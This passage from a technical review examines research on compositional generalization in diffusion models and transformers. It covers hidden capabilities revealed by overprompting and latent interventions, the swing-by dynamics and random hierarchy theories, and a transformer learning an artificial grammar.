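One such hypothesis is that a network can combine concepts only if it handles them separately. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, studied this with CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of several simple objects. In some set-ups but not others, diffusion models could draw scenes with more objects than they had seen in training. In the successful models, the prediction for each part of the picture depended mainly on nearby pixels and on the relevant part of the description. The failing models lacked this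 local structure. When Bradley built it into a model that had failed, the model succeeded.

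## Capabilities that exist before prompts bring them out

In the study by Okawa and colleagues, the network could draw large blue triangles about 20 epochs before it could draw small ones. A network may be able to draw an unseen combination for some time before an ordinary prompt makes it do so. Park and colleagues, three of whom worked on the earlier study, tested this idea by requesting the same picture in several ways throughout training.

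### Concept space and concept signal

A concept space is a plot with one axis for each concept. The main experiment has two concepts, colour and size. One axis shows how blue the network's pictures look to a classifier, and the other shows how small the objects look. Large red circles belong in the bottom left corner and small blue circles in the top right. For a given prompt, each checkpoint gives one point, and the points form a path through training.

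This plot separately shows the scores that Okawa and colleagues multiplied in their product rule. If the prompt asks for small blue circles, a network that draws small red circles and one that draws large blue circles appear in opposite corners.

In symbols, the concept signal (how strongly the pictures change when one concept changes) is

σ_i = |∂G(z)/∂z_i|

where *z* is the list of concept values, *G* is the data-generating process that turns the list into a picture, and *z_i* is the value of one concept. Because the training error adds up over the pixels, the network gains more from learning a concept that changes them a lot.

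Park and colleagues varied the signal for colour by changing the contrast between red and blue. In the strongest version, the average red was (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and the average blue was (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), in amounts of red, green and blue light. In a weak version, they were (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), two similar greyish tones. They also varied the size difference between large and small circles. For both concepts, the network needed fewer training steps to reach 80% accuracy on the unseen combination when the signal was stronger.

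### From small red circles to small blue ones

Small blue circles were again the only combination missing from the training set. The pictures measured 32 by 32 pixels, with the circles at random positions, and the prompts were lists of numbers for colour and size. Training lasted 20,000 steps.

If size has the stronger signal and the prompt asks for a small blue circle, the path first heads towards the corner for small red circles, because the network gets the size right but not the colour. It then turns sharply towards the corner for small blue circles. If colour has the stronger signal, the network starts by drawing large blue circles, so the path bends the other way.

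Park and colleagues call the early stage concept memorization. The network responds to the unfamiliar prompt much as it would to a prompt for one of its training classes, and the concept with the stronger signal determines which class. When the two signals are very unequal, the path runs closer to the wrong corner and the network takes longer to reach the right one. If a developer stopped training too early, the generator would therefore respond to unfamiliar prompts with images like those of its training classes.

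The usual measurements, training loss and accuracy, don't show when the turn happens. The results did not change qualitatively when the researchers varied the batch size, network width, learning rate and initial parameters.

### An equation for the turn

Park and colleagues describe the path with a small set of equations. Let z₁ be the colour score and z₂ the size score for the small blue circle, with 1 meaning correct. If size has the stronger signal, the two scores move downhill on the function

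L = (1/2a)(d(t) − z₁)² + (a/2)(1 − z₂)²

which means that they change at the rates

dz₁/dt = (d(t) − z₁)/a and dz₂/dt = a(1 − z₂)

Each score moves towards a target, and it slows down as it gets close. The target for size is 1 from the beginning. The target for colour is d(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−(t − t̂))), which starts near 0, the value for red, and switches to 1, the value for blue, around time t̂. The number *a* depends on the difference between the two concept signals, and if it is above 1, size moves faster than colour. (The printed formula assigns this case to a stronger colour signal, which contradicts the paper's description of the targets. The version here follows the description.)

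With *a* = 2, t̂ = 10 and both scores starting at zero, the size score reaches 98% by time 2, while the colour score is still almost zero. The colour score is 21% at time 10 and 88% at time 15. On the plot, the path climbs straight up towards small red circles and then turns right towards small blue ones.

The simulated paths look like the measured ones, but the researchers built the detour into the equation. They chose the incorrect initial target and the time of the switch to match their observations. The equation describes the turn in two stages, but it doesn't include the network's parameters or how training adjusts them, and it doesn't explain why a network would turn or predict when. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2025) later presented a theory that derives such paths.

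### Three ways to ask for the same picture

Park and colleagues hypothesized from the two stages that at the turn the network becomes able to vary colour and size separately, and that it only later learns to do so in response to ordinary prompts. To test this, they chose a setting in which the colour signal was fairly weak, so the network began by drawing small red circles. They trained five networks with different seeds and tried three ways of getting small blue circles from the checkpoints.

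The ordinary prompt gave the colour and size that define a small blue circle in the data. Overprompting exaggerated the colour. If the average blue in training was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the researchers tried that value and four bluer ones, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and reported the best of the five results.

The remaining method, a latent intervention, changes the network's internal representation of the prompt while it generates the picture. A small part of the network, the embedding module, first converts the prompt into a vector *h*, a list of numbers that the rest of the network uses. The researchers replaced *h* with

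h′ = h + αh_blue − βh_large

To find h_blue, they fed the embedding module a strongly blue prompt to get a direction, then took the component of *h* along that direction. They found h_large the same way, using a prompt for a large size. They tried four values of α from 0.1 to 4 and four values of β from 0.1 to 1.

Latent intervention and overprompting both produced small blue circles from about step 6,000 with every seed, which was also when the path turned in concept space. With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps and others failed.

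From this, Park and colleagues propose the hidden-capability hypothesis: generative models acquire some capabilities suddenly and at a consistent point in training, but ordinary prompts may fail to bring them out. They also describe learning a concept as a phase transition and suggest that the delay before ordinary prompts work can be arbitrarily long.

The experiment gives good evidence for a delay in this kind of network. The researchers did not test for statistical significance, but the difference between the methods is large and appears in all five runs. There is weaker evidence that the capability appears suddenly, because accuracy here is another all-or-nothing score that can make gradual improvement look like a jump.

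The researchers also argue for suddenness using classifier-free guidance, a common way to make image generators follow their prompts more closely. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program then exaggerates the difference. If the capability grew gradually, stronger guidance should bring it out earlier and smooth away the turn. The turn remained at every strength they tried and was perhaps even sharper, and guidance helped only after the turn.

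The name "hidden capability" is slightly misleading here, because the path turns under ordinary prompts even while the pictures are still wrong. A researcher with a classifier for each concept could spot the turn without any intervention. Park and colleagues use such turns in an experiment with background colour as a third concept. Ordinary prompts still failed for two of the unseen combinations after 80,000 steps, but the researchers concluded from sharp turns in the paths that the network could already vary the background. They do not report an intervention that confirms this.

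### Moving the final embedding module into earlier checkpoints

If the network can already draw small blue circles at step 6,000, something must stop the ordinary prompt from working. The embedding module is an obvious candidate. It may give the rest of the network a poor representation of the unfamiliar combination, with "small" still partly mixed with "red".

Park and colleagues tested this by inserting the embedding module from the end of training into earlier checkpoints of the same run. They left the rest of each checkpoint unchanged and used the ordinary prompt. In some runs, the modified checkpoints generated small blue circles from about the same step at which overprompting and latent intervention began to work. In other runs, the swap did not help.

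In the main text, the researchers say the swap works on the condition that the final network itself responds to ordinary prompts. This makes sense, because a module that never learned to describe small blue circles properly cannot fix an earlier checkpoint. They conclude that later learning mainly aligns the prompts with representations the rest of the network can already use. In the appendix, they claim only that the two parts might have separate roles in some runs.

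When the swap works, it is valuable evidence because the researchers did not have to choose a direction or a strength. The network received its information by the same route that ordinary prompts use at the end of training. But the imported module came from a later stage, so the experiment shows that the late learning was in the embedding module, not that the earlier network was complete.

### Prompts with the colour missing

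Real captions leave out details. People rarely write "red strawberry", for example, because most strawberries are red. Park and colleagues show that PixArt-α, a text-to-image model, drew a red strawberry when prompted for a yellow one. They suspected that missing words make it harder for a network to separate concepts, and tested this with coloured shapes.

The training classes were red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and the test was a blue triangle. The researchers removed the colour word from a share of the prompts for red triangles and left all other prompts complete. As that share rose, the network took longer to learn the unseen combination, and the triangles it drew for the prompt "blue triangle" changed from blue to purple to red. When every red-triangle prompt lacked its colour word, the network drew only red triangles.

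A variant of the earlier equation describes this shift by setting the target for the colour score to 1 − 0.01α, where α is the percentage of red-triangle prompts without a colour. At 50%, the score settles at 0.5, halfway between red and blue, which fits the purple triangles. The equation may describe the average of several runs, but it cannot account for differences between them because it gives every run the same final score. In five separate runs at 50%, ordinary prompts still failed after 2,000 steps in three runs and succeeded in the other two.

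Overprompting worked much better in the same setting, reaching 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps. Incomplete captions had made ordinary prompts unreliable, but the network could still draw a blue triangle if the prompt asked for an exaggerated blue. The researchers tested hidden capabilities only at the 50% level, so their results don't show whether overprompting would still work when the colour word is always missing, which would be closer to the strawberry case.

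### Women with hats

Park and colleagues also trained their diffusion model on CelebA photographs, for two million steps. In one experiment, the concepts were gender and hats, and the combination left out of training was a woman wearing a hat. The network never learned to produce this combination from ordinary prompts, and its learning path in concept space ended near women without hats.

With latent interventions, accuracy on women with hats began to rise near step 500,000. The delay is at least 1.5 million steps, compared with about 2,000 for the circles in the runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked. This result is the clearest sign that the effect is not limited to drawings of simple shapes.

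This result is harder to interpret than the one with circles, though. Some of the networks trained on circles later drew small blue ones in response to ordinary prompts, which confirms that this kind of network can learn to do so without intervention. There is no such confirmation for the hats, so the intervention is the only evidence that the network could already combine women and hats.

The result for a second pair of concepts, gender and smiling, was ambiguous. According to the main text, the network learned to generate the unseen combination, smiling women, after a sudden turn. The appendix also describes a turn, but says the network had not fully learned the combination after two million steps, and that improving on one concept made it worse at the other. The appendix is more detailed and probably more reliable.

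### Competence and performance

Park and colleagues frame their result using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as the knowledge a system has and performance as how it behaves when prompted to use that knowledge. A fluent English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a mistake of performance, while someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence in Mandarin.

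Psychologists separate what people know from what their behavior shows by removing obstacles unrelated to the knowledge. Babies, for example, may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers show them objects that seem to float, babies stare longer at these than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

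Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the case that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. People raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and taught him American Sign Language, which does not require speech. He learned some words and short phrases but never the language's grammar. This makes Firestone more confident that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

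It is not obvious that machines have knowledge in the human sense, so Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily accept that a language model can succeed without competence, as a student can by cheating, but too rarely consider that it might fail despite being competent.

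One example of such a failure involves grammar. A researcher can ask a language model which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or compare the probabilities that the model gives to each. Hu and Frank found that the probabilities often reveal more sensitivity to grammar than the model's explicit answers, because answering a question about grammar is a task in its own right.

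Another of Millière and Rathkopf's examples is closer to the image experiments. A small transformer trained on modular addition can form a general method for solving the problems while memorised answers still interfere with its output, which they call mechanistic interference. Its test score improves fully only after training has removed the memorised answers. Concept memorization could be a similar case, in which a stored link between "small" and "red" overrides an ability to vary colour. Park and colleagues distinguish their finding from the modular addition studies, where the useful representation builds up gradually. They say the change in their own experiment is sudden even inside the network.

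The distinction depends on what one counts as ideal conditions. Park and colleagues use a permissive definition, under which a network has the capability to alter a concept if it can start from any training class and produce the class that differs in that concept, however the researcher brings this about. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It is unclear how this applies to the network at step 6,500. If an ordinary prompt for a small blue circle counts as making it try, the network lacks the capability. But if the embedding module has turned the request into something closer to a small red circle, one could say that the drawing part of the network has not yet tried.

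*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (changing a model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs further training. By this standard, the ability to draw small blue circles is latent at step 6,500. The swapped embedding module falls between the two categories because it requires no new training of the checkpoint but adds parameters from a network that has trained for longer.

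### The objection that the intervention does the work

To produce small blue circles, the network had to combine "small" with "blue", and the latent intervention adds blue and subtracts large. A sceptic could argue that the intervention itself supplies the missing ability, in which case success at step 6,000 is weak evidence of what the network had learned.

The best reply is that the same interventions fail on earlier checkpoints. If adding blue and subtracting large were enough to produce a small blue circle, it should have worked at step 3,000 too. Something in the network must have changed by about step 6,000 for the interventions to work. As with Nim Chimpsky, special help made no difference to the earlier network, so it probably lacked the ability. Overprompting strengthens the reply because it starts to work at about the same step without altering the network's internals.

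Research on language models also suggests that steering cannot easily supply what a model lacks. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering can change the style of a model's answers but does not add missing knowledge about a person the model is imitating.

However, the failures before the turn do not show how complete the ability was afterwards. The network may have acquired only part of what it needed by step 6,000, with the intervention supplying the rest. Overprompting is slight evidence for this, because the researchers had to ask for a stronger blue than the one in the training data to get a circle that the classifier accepted as blue. Perhaps the network had begun to change the colour of small circles, but too weakly, and the exaggerated prompt pushed the result past the boundary between red and blue.

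If so, the date of 6,000 steps depends partly on the strength of the intervention. A weak response to colour might exist at step 5,000 but be too small for any of the tested strengths to amplify enough. The researchers write that nothing could produce the right pictures before the turn "regardless of the protocol", which goes further than their evidence because they tried a limited set of directions and strengths. The capability appeared no later than the step at which these began to work, and an untested method might be able to bring it out earlier.

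Another problem is that the intervention may work by a different route from the one ordinary prompts use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that changing part of a model's internal activity can produce the expected output by activating a dormant pathway, which plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even an intervention no larger than the natural difference between two internal states can activate such a pathway.

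Failure before the turn doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, since the pathway might itself form around step 6,000. It would still count as a hidden capability under Park and colleagues' definition, because the network could produce the picture. But it would undermine their account of later training, in which ordinary prompts gradually come to elicit the same ability. The swapped embedding module partly addresses this concern because it uses the normal route from the prompt to the picture, but the swap worked only in some runs.

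Experiments on language models show which additional controls would help. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a steering vector with random vectors of the same length and with a vector from a different task. It also rescales the steering vector to match the size of the change that a correct prompt would cause. Park and colleagues report no comparison of this kind. If a random vector of equal length also turned red circles blue at step 6,000, there would be little reason to attribute the change to the direction they call "blue". If the intervention worked when scaled to match a prompt's effect, it would be harder to argue that its size alone had produced the result.

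One could also look for the capability without intervening. *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability Before Behavior in Diffusion Models* (2024), an earlier workshop version of the study, suggests measuring how well the embeddings separate the concepts. This would avoid the objection that the experimenter supplied the ability, but a network might represent colour and size separately and still be unable to use both when it draws.

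## Two mathematical models of the order of learning

Park and colleagues' equation for the turn in concept space fits their measurements partly because they chose the time of the turn themselves. Two later theories derive an order of learning from the training data. Yang and colleagues, four of whom worked on the earlier study, derive when a network learns each concept during training. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) derives how many examples a network needs before it can follow each level of an artificial grammar.

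### A network that learns to copy its input

If a perfect image generator receives a prompt for a small blue circle, a classifier will score its picture as small and blue, so the output equals the input in concept space. Yang and colleagues based the structured identity mapping task on this observation. In this task, a network receives a list of numbers and must return the same list.

The training points form *K* clusters, one per concept. Cluster *k* lies on axis *k* at a distance μ_k from the origin, which represents the concept signal. The spread of the points along that axis, σ_k, represents the diversity of the data. The test point combines all the clusters by having the coordinate μ_k on every axis *k*.

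Suppose the first axis is colour, with a signal of 1, and the second is size, with a signal of 2. Large blue circles lie around (1, 0) and small red circles around (0, 2). An optional cluster at the origin can stand for large red circles. The test point is (1, 2), a small blue circle.

### Why the stronger concept comes first

The simplest network for this task is a table of weights, where w_ki is the effect of input *i* on output *k*. To copy its input, the network needs weights of 1 on the diagonal, where *i* and *k* are the same, and 0 everywhere else. With enough data, the average training loss is

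L = ½ Σ a_i (w_ki − c_ki)²

where the sum runs over all the weights and c_ki is the correct value, 1 or 0. The factor a_i is the average squared size of input *i*:

a_i = σ_i² + μ_i²/K

The signal is divided by *K* because only one cluster in *K* lies on that axis. Training moves each weight downhill on the loss, at the rate

dw_ki/dt = −a_i (w_ki − c_ki)

The gap between a weight and its correct value therefore shrinks in proportion to e^(−a_i t). If all the weights start close to zero, output *k* at the test point is

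μ_k (1 − e^(−a_k t))

With signals of 1 and 2 and a spread of 0.05 on both axes, *a* is about 0.5 for colour and 2.0 for size. The network reaches 90% of the correct size at time 1.15 and 90% of the correct colour at time 4.6. Doubling a signal cuts the learning time to about a quarter because *a* depends on the square of the signal.

More diverse data also speed up learning, and Yang and colleagues found that enough diversity could reverse the order of learning. But in this example, the model learns colour before size only when the spread in colour exceeds about 1.2. The small red circles around (0, 2) would then vary so much in colour that many would lie near (1, 2), so the test combination would no longer be unseen.

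The formula can also cover rare concepts. Replacing 1/K with the actual share of training points in a cluster shows that a smaller share slows learning. This fits Okawa and colleagues' explanation of why blue appeared late.

However, the linear network does not reproduce two of the earlier observations. Each output starts rising immediately and slows as it nears its target, so there is no flat stretch or sudden onset. Each concept also develops independently of the others, so the network would get blue right on small triangles at the same time as on large ones. Okawa and colleagues saw a delay of about 20 epochs between the two.

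### How the error can rise again

A two-layer network behaves differently even if it is still linear. Yang and colleagues analysed the case f(x) = UUᵀx, in which the table of weights is a matrix *U* multiplied by its own transpose. Training adjusts *U*, so the weights in the table no longer change independently.

If one ignores the influence of the other weights, each diagonal weight follows

dw/dt = 2a w(1 − w)

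This is the logistic equation, which gives an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to *w*, which starts small, and it stops when *w* reaches 1. If the colour weight starts at 0.001, it reaches 10% at time 4.7 and 90% at time 9.1. In the linear network, the same weight passed 10% at time 0.2. Adding a second layer is therefore enough to produce a flat stretch followed by a rise, even with a smooth score and a single concept. A smaller starting value lengthens the flat stretch.

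The off-diagonal weights cause the error to rise again. One of them determines how much the size input affects the colour output. Its correct value is zero, but while all the weights are tiny, they all grow, including those that should be zero. In the example, the early growth rates are about 4.0 for the size weight, 2.5 for this off-diagonal weight and 1.0 for the colour weight. The incorrect connection from size to colour therefore grows faster than the correct connection for colour.

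If the cross-weight starts positive, the network makes small objects slightly blue. This moves its output for a small blue circle in the right direction, so the error on this unseen combination falls. But the network has not learned to use the colour input, and it makes small red circles bluish too. Once the size weight passes about 0.77, the cross-weight begins to shrink. The output for a small blue circle then moves back towards a small red circle, and the error rises. The error falls again when the colour weight later grows.

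Yang and colleagues call this detour swing-by dynamics. The error on the training data falls throughout. With three or four concepts, the error on the unseen combination can fall three or four separate times, but the researchers had to tune the signals and choose particular random seeds to produce this. The effect is strongest in deeper networks with few input dimensions. With 64 dimensions, progress on the unseen combination slowed at some point but did not reverse.

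The proof requires small starting values and clearly different signals. When these conditions fail, a cross-weight can grow large enough to push a diagonal weight to zero before that weight can grow. In one run with three concepts, the network ended up combining only two of them. This could be why some of the circle networks never responded correctly to ordinary prompts. However, those networks still responded to exaggerated prompts, whereas in the linear theory a colour weight of zero gives no colour however strong the prompt is.

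The theory also shows how overprompting could amplify a weak response to colour. In a linear network the output is proportional to the input, so a prompt with twice the blue produces the same output with half the colour weight. But a stronger exaggeration would then work even earlier, and the theory does not predict a fixed step, such as 6,000.

### The test on circles

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues repeated the diffusion-model experiment in which small blue circles are missing from the training data. They varied the difference between red and blue from 0.2 to 0.7 and averaged the classifier's scores over 32 pictures and five random seeds.

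The order of learning and the bend in the path again depended on the colour signal. The error in concept space fell, rose and fell again, which was a new result. Movement through concept space also slowed roughly exponentially, as the linear formula predicts.

This supports the theory's description of the path better than its explanation. The cross-weights are as likely to start negative as positive, so their effects should tend to cancel out when averaged over many runs. Chance could still affect an average of five runs, but the curve might also have another cause. The paper reports no measurement inside the diffusion model that corresponds to the cross-weights. The test also used the kind of picture that inspired the theory, so it does not show that the theory applies to other data.

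### A grammar with levels

Favero and colleagues consider data in which small parts form larger parts, as words form phrases and phrases form sentences. Their artificial language, the random hierarchy model, has a top symbol and several hidden levels between it and the visible tokens. Four numbers define it:

- *L* is the number of hidden levels, including the top one.
- *s* is the number of symbols that replace each symbol on the level above.
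- *v* is the number of different symbols available at each level.
- *m* is the number of ways to replace each symbol, which the researchers call synonyms.

To produce a sentence, a program picks a top symbol at random, replaces it with one of its *m* strings of *s* symbols, and repeats this for each new symbol until it reaches the tokens. It draws the rules at random once and keeps them fixed. All *m* options are equally likely, and no two symbols share a string, so every string of *s* tokens has only one possible parent.

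With *L* = 3, *s* = 2, *v* = 16 and *m* = 4, one symbol at level 3 becomes two at level 2, four at level 1 and eight tokens. The rules allow 16 × 4 = 64 of the 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs of tokens. If they allowed all 256, the hierarchy would place no constraint on the sentences, as *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) points out. Generating a sentence takes one choice of top symbol and seven choices of rule, so there are 16 × 4⁷ = 262,144 possible sentences.

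For the lowest rules, the network has to memorise the valid strings of tokens, which takes a number of training sentences proportional to *vm*. For the rules at a higher level ℓ, the number is

P_ℓ ~ v m^(ℓ+1)

The table applies these formulas to the example.

| What the network learns | Formula | Training sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: which pairs of tokens are valid | vm | 64 |
| Level 2: which pairs of level-1 symbols are valid | vm³ | 1,024 |
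| Level 3: which pairs of level-2 symbols are valid | vm⁴ | 4,096 |

These numbers are rough, because the formulas leave out constant factors and assume that *v* and *m* are large. The ratios matter more. Each level after the second multiplies the data needed by *m* and the sentence length by *s*. In this example, doubling the sentence length quadruples the data needed. The network could learn all the rules from about 1.6% of the possible sentences.

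### How shared contexts produce the thresholds

The network is never given the hidden symbols, so it has to infer them from which tokens occur near each other. In English, "the dog" and "my cat" both occur before "slept", and somebody who didn't know the language could guess from many such cases that the two phrases play the same role. In the artificial language, two pairs of tokens that stand for the same hidden symbol have exactly the same neighbours with the same frequencies, so a network can learn to treat the two pairs as equivalent. Favero and colleagues compare this process to word2vec, an older method that represents words by predicting their neighbours.

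Grouping reduces the number of combinations the network has to distinguish at the next level. In the example, the 16 symbols at level 2 can produce 1,024 different strings of four tokens. Once the network has replaced each pair of tokens with its level-1 symbol, only 64 pairs of symbols remain, and it can group those by their neighbours in the same way.

The thresholds arise because the network estimates these frequencies from a limited number of sentences. The useful signal is the correlation between a token and a nearby group, meaning how much more or less often they occur together than chance would predict. For the rules at level ℓ, its typical size is

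1/√(v³ m^(ℓ+2))

while the random error in a count over *P* sentences is about

1/√(v² m P)

The two are equal when *P* is v m^(ℓ+1), which is the formula above. At each higher level, one more random choice among *m* options separates the token from the group, which divides the correlation by √m. Because the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences, the network needs *m* times as many sentences to detect the weaker correlation.

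A threshold of this kind marks the point where a signal rises above sampling noise. Unlike a percolation threshold, it does not depend on parts joining into a larger whole. The formula gives the amount of data at which a level becomes learnable, but not how steeply the score then rises.

The calculation shows when the information is available in the data, but Favero and colleagues have to assume that the network learns a rule as soon as the relevant correlation becomes detectable. They derive this from a training step only for a simple linear model at the lowest level. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) gives a proof for a related task, in which a deep convolutional network classifies sentences by their top symbol and learns the grammar level by level. Classification with labels needs less data than generating valid sentences, about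 m^L examples rather than m^(L+1), according to *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026).

### Tests on artificial sentences

Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on sentences from the artificial language, had each generate 1,024 new sentences, and measured the share that obeyed the rules at each level. The models learned the lower levels first. With an intermediate amount of data, they produced sentences whose neighbouring tokens fitted together but whose larger parts did not. The models learned the levels in the same order when every training step used fresh sentences, so repeated passes over the same data cannot be the cause of that order.

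The researchers also tested the formula's dependence on *m*. In a language with two hidden levels, they measured how much data a model needed before half of its sentences obeyed the top-level rules. This grew roughly as m³, as predicted. A simple algorithm that only groups strings by their correlations needed similar amounts of data, and for three levels the amount it needed grew as m⁴.

Measurements inside the network agree with the proposed mechanism. The researchers swapped strings for their synonyms and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. The network began to follow the rules at one level when swapping synonyms at the level below stopped changing that activity. For the artificial language, there is good evidence for the order of learning, for the way the thresholds grow and for the grouping that produces them.

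### Tests on web text and photographs

For natural text, Favero and colleagues trained MD4, a diffusion language model that learns to fill in hidden tokens. They trained the model, which had about 165 million parameters, for one pass over OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 10 billion tokens. They then generated about a million tokens from each of several checkpoints and measured the correlation between tokens at different distances from each other.

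These correlations were no larger than the sampling noise until the model had trained on about 70 million tokens. They then extended over longer and longer distances. After about a billion tokens, the model wrote sentences such as "I sort came to smile around, because I was in China okay", which contain short stretches of plausible English but don't make sense as a whole.

As a second check, the researchers had another language model, LLaMA-2-7B, predict tokens in the generated text from contexts of different lengths. If a text is coherent only over short distances, extra context soon stops helping. The length at which it stopped helping grew as the model that generated the text was trained for longer.

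For images, they trained a model with about 120 million parameters on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, for ten epochs. At each checkpoint they generated 10,000 pictures and fed them, along with real photographs, into ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise objects. Its early layers respond to local features such as textures, and its deeper layers to more abstract ones. The generated pictures came to resemble the real ones first in the early layers and later in the deeper ones.

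These results confirm the qualitative order of learning, from local to global. They do not test the numerical thresholds, because nobody knows what values of *v*, *m* or *L* would describe English or photographs, and Favero and colleagues do not estimate any. They also do not show a separate jump for each level. In the text experiment, the range of the correlations grew progressively.

Even the order of learning is weaker evidence for a hidden grammar than it seems. Deeper layers of ResNet-18 compute their responses from earlier ones, so pictures with the wrong textures will probably produce the wrong responses in the deeper layers too. In text, distant words are more weakly correlated than close ones, so a model would need more data to learn the distant correlations whether or not a hierarchy produced them. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses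 this to make a quantitative prediction without assuming a hierarchy. If correlations in a text fall with distance *n* as n^(−β), the length of context a model can use grows with the number of training tokens *P* as P^(1/(2β)), which is a smooth increase without steps.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) gives a reason why the order matters. Theories that describe data only by averages over pairs of variables, such as two pixels, predict that a diffusion model learns the patterns with the most variance first. In pictures these are the broad patterns, so global structure should come before detail. The generated photographs fit neither account perfectly. They began as textures, then showed broad areas of colour and vague structures, and finally recognisable parts of objects.

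### What each theory assumes about the data

The linear calculation by Yang and colleagues is the kind of theory that Favero criticises, because the data enter it only through *a*, the average squared size of each input. The two theories do not directly contradict each other, because Yang's ranks concepts by how strongly they change the data, while Favero's ranks rules by their level in a hierarchy. But they show how much the predicted order depends on what the researcher treats as the unit of learning.

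In the structured identity mapping task, colour and size reach the network as separate numbers, so it doesn't have to learn to separate them, as a model trained on pictures and captions must. With the concepts already separated, the theory derives from the training process both the order in which the network learns them and the temporary rise in error. The theory assumes unlimited data, so it cannot predict how many examples the network needs to learn a concept.

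In the random hierarchy model, the network must discover the hidden symbols, which is harder and more realistic. But the model assumes that every sentence has the same regular tree, that the rules are random and that no string is ambiguous. Favero lists these as limitations, since natural sentences vary in structure and people often need the wider context to interpret a phrase. He also says that a full theory of how training builds these levels is still missing.

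The grammar also lacks rare examples. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) notes that all valid sentences are equally likely because all the rules are. Its version of the grammar makes some rules at one level much more common than others, just as some words are more common in natural language. With unequal frequencies, a common rule at a high level might become detectable before a rare one at a low level, and the order of levels could become less clear.

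Neither theory predicts what happens as a model grows. Yang and colleagues study learning over training time in a network with enough capacity for the task, and Favero and colleagues vary the amount of data in networks large enough to memorise their training sets. Explaining the 2022 jumps would also require a theory of which concepts or levels a smaller network cannot learn.

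## A transformer learning an artificial language

In the random hierarchy model, any sentence that follows the grammar is valid. Lubana and colleagues used a language that also has rules about which words can go together. They tracked when a small transformer learned each set of rules, and when it improved at tasks that use the language.

### Building a sentence

A program first writes a sequence of parts of speech. Every sequence has a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and the program fills these out by choosing between options with fixed probabilities. The noun phrase has a single subject 80% of the time and otherwise joins several with conjunctions. Each subject gets an adjective 80% of the time. The verb phrase can be:

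- a linking verb, such as "has", and a descriptor, which is a word for a property (40%)
- an ordinary verb, a preposition and one or more objects (40%)
- two verb phrases joined by a conjunction (20%)

A descriptor gets its own adjective 80% of the time. The sequence "adjective, subject, linking verb, adjective, descriptor" therefore has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 20%.

The program then replaces each part of speech with a word. It picks a subject, say subj5, and a descriptor that can go with it, say descriptor1496. The adjectives come from two lists, one for subjects and objects and one for descriptors. The finished sentence is "eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496", which is built roughly like "old lawyer is very tall". For a sentence with an ordinary verb, the program picks the verb first and then picks objects and subjects that can go with it.

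Type constraints are the rules about which words suit each other. The language has 900 entities (subjects and objects) and 18,000 properties, divided into 10 concept classes. In this experiment, a concept class is a group of entities, such as humans, that all have the same valid properties. Each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties.

The researchers linked each entity to a random 15% of its class's properties, or 270, so the training sentences can contain at most 243,000 of the 1.62 million valid pairs. Two entities from the same class share about 40 linked properties on average, while entities from different classes share none. The network isn't given each word's class, but it could infer the class from this overlap.

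### The three tasks

The transformer has two layers, each with two attention heads, and treats every word as one token. It trains on 128 new sentences per iteration (training step), for up to 100,000 iterations. The program presents each sentence as one of three tasks.

| Task | Share of training | What the network receives | What it should write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 80% | Nothing | Any valid sentence |
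| Unscrambling | 10% | has eAdj19 descriptor1496 pAdj7 subj5 | eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496 |
| Conditional generation | 10% | subj5 descriptor1496 | A valid sentence with both words |

For free generation, a parser checked the grammar of the network's sentences. One type check tested whether subjects, verbs and objects matched, and another tested whether entities and descriptors matched. For unscrambling, the researchers measured how often the whole sentence was right and what share of the words were in the right position. For conditional generation, they measured the share of the requested words that appeared in the answer.

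### What the network learned, and when

The network began to write grammatical sentences after about 100 iterations. At the same time, it started to put a larger share of words in the right position when unscrambling, but it still did poorly overall on that task and on conditional generation. Its grammar score first reached its maximum at around 1,000 iterations.

At that point, the score on the check of subjects, verbs and objects jumped from almost zero to nearly perfect, and the loss fell suddenly. Unscrambling and conditional generation improved sharply soon afterwards. Most of the gain in unscrambling came from sentences with ordinary verbs.

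The score on the descriptor check at first rose only to slightly above 10%. A network that wrote grammatical sentences but picked descriptors at random would score 10%, because one descriptor in ten belongs to the right class. The score began to climb again at roughly 10,000 iterations and later reached 30 to 35%. The other two tasks began to improve again slightly later.

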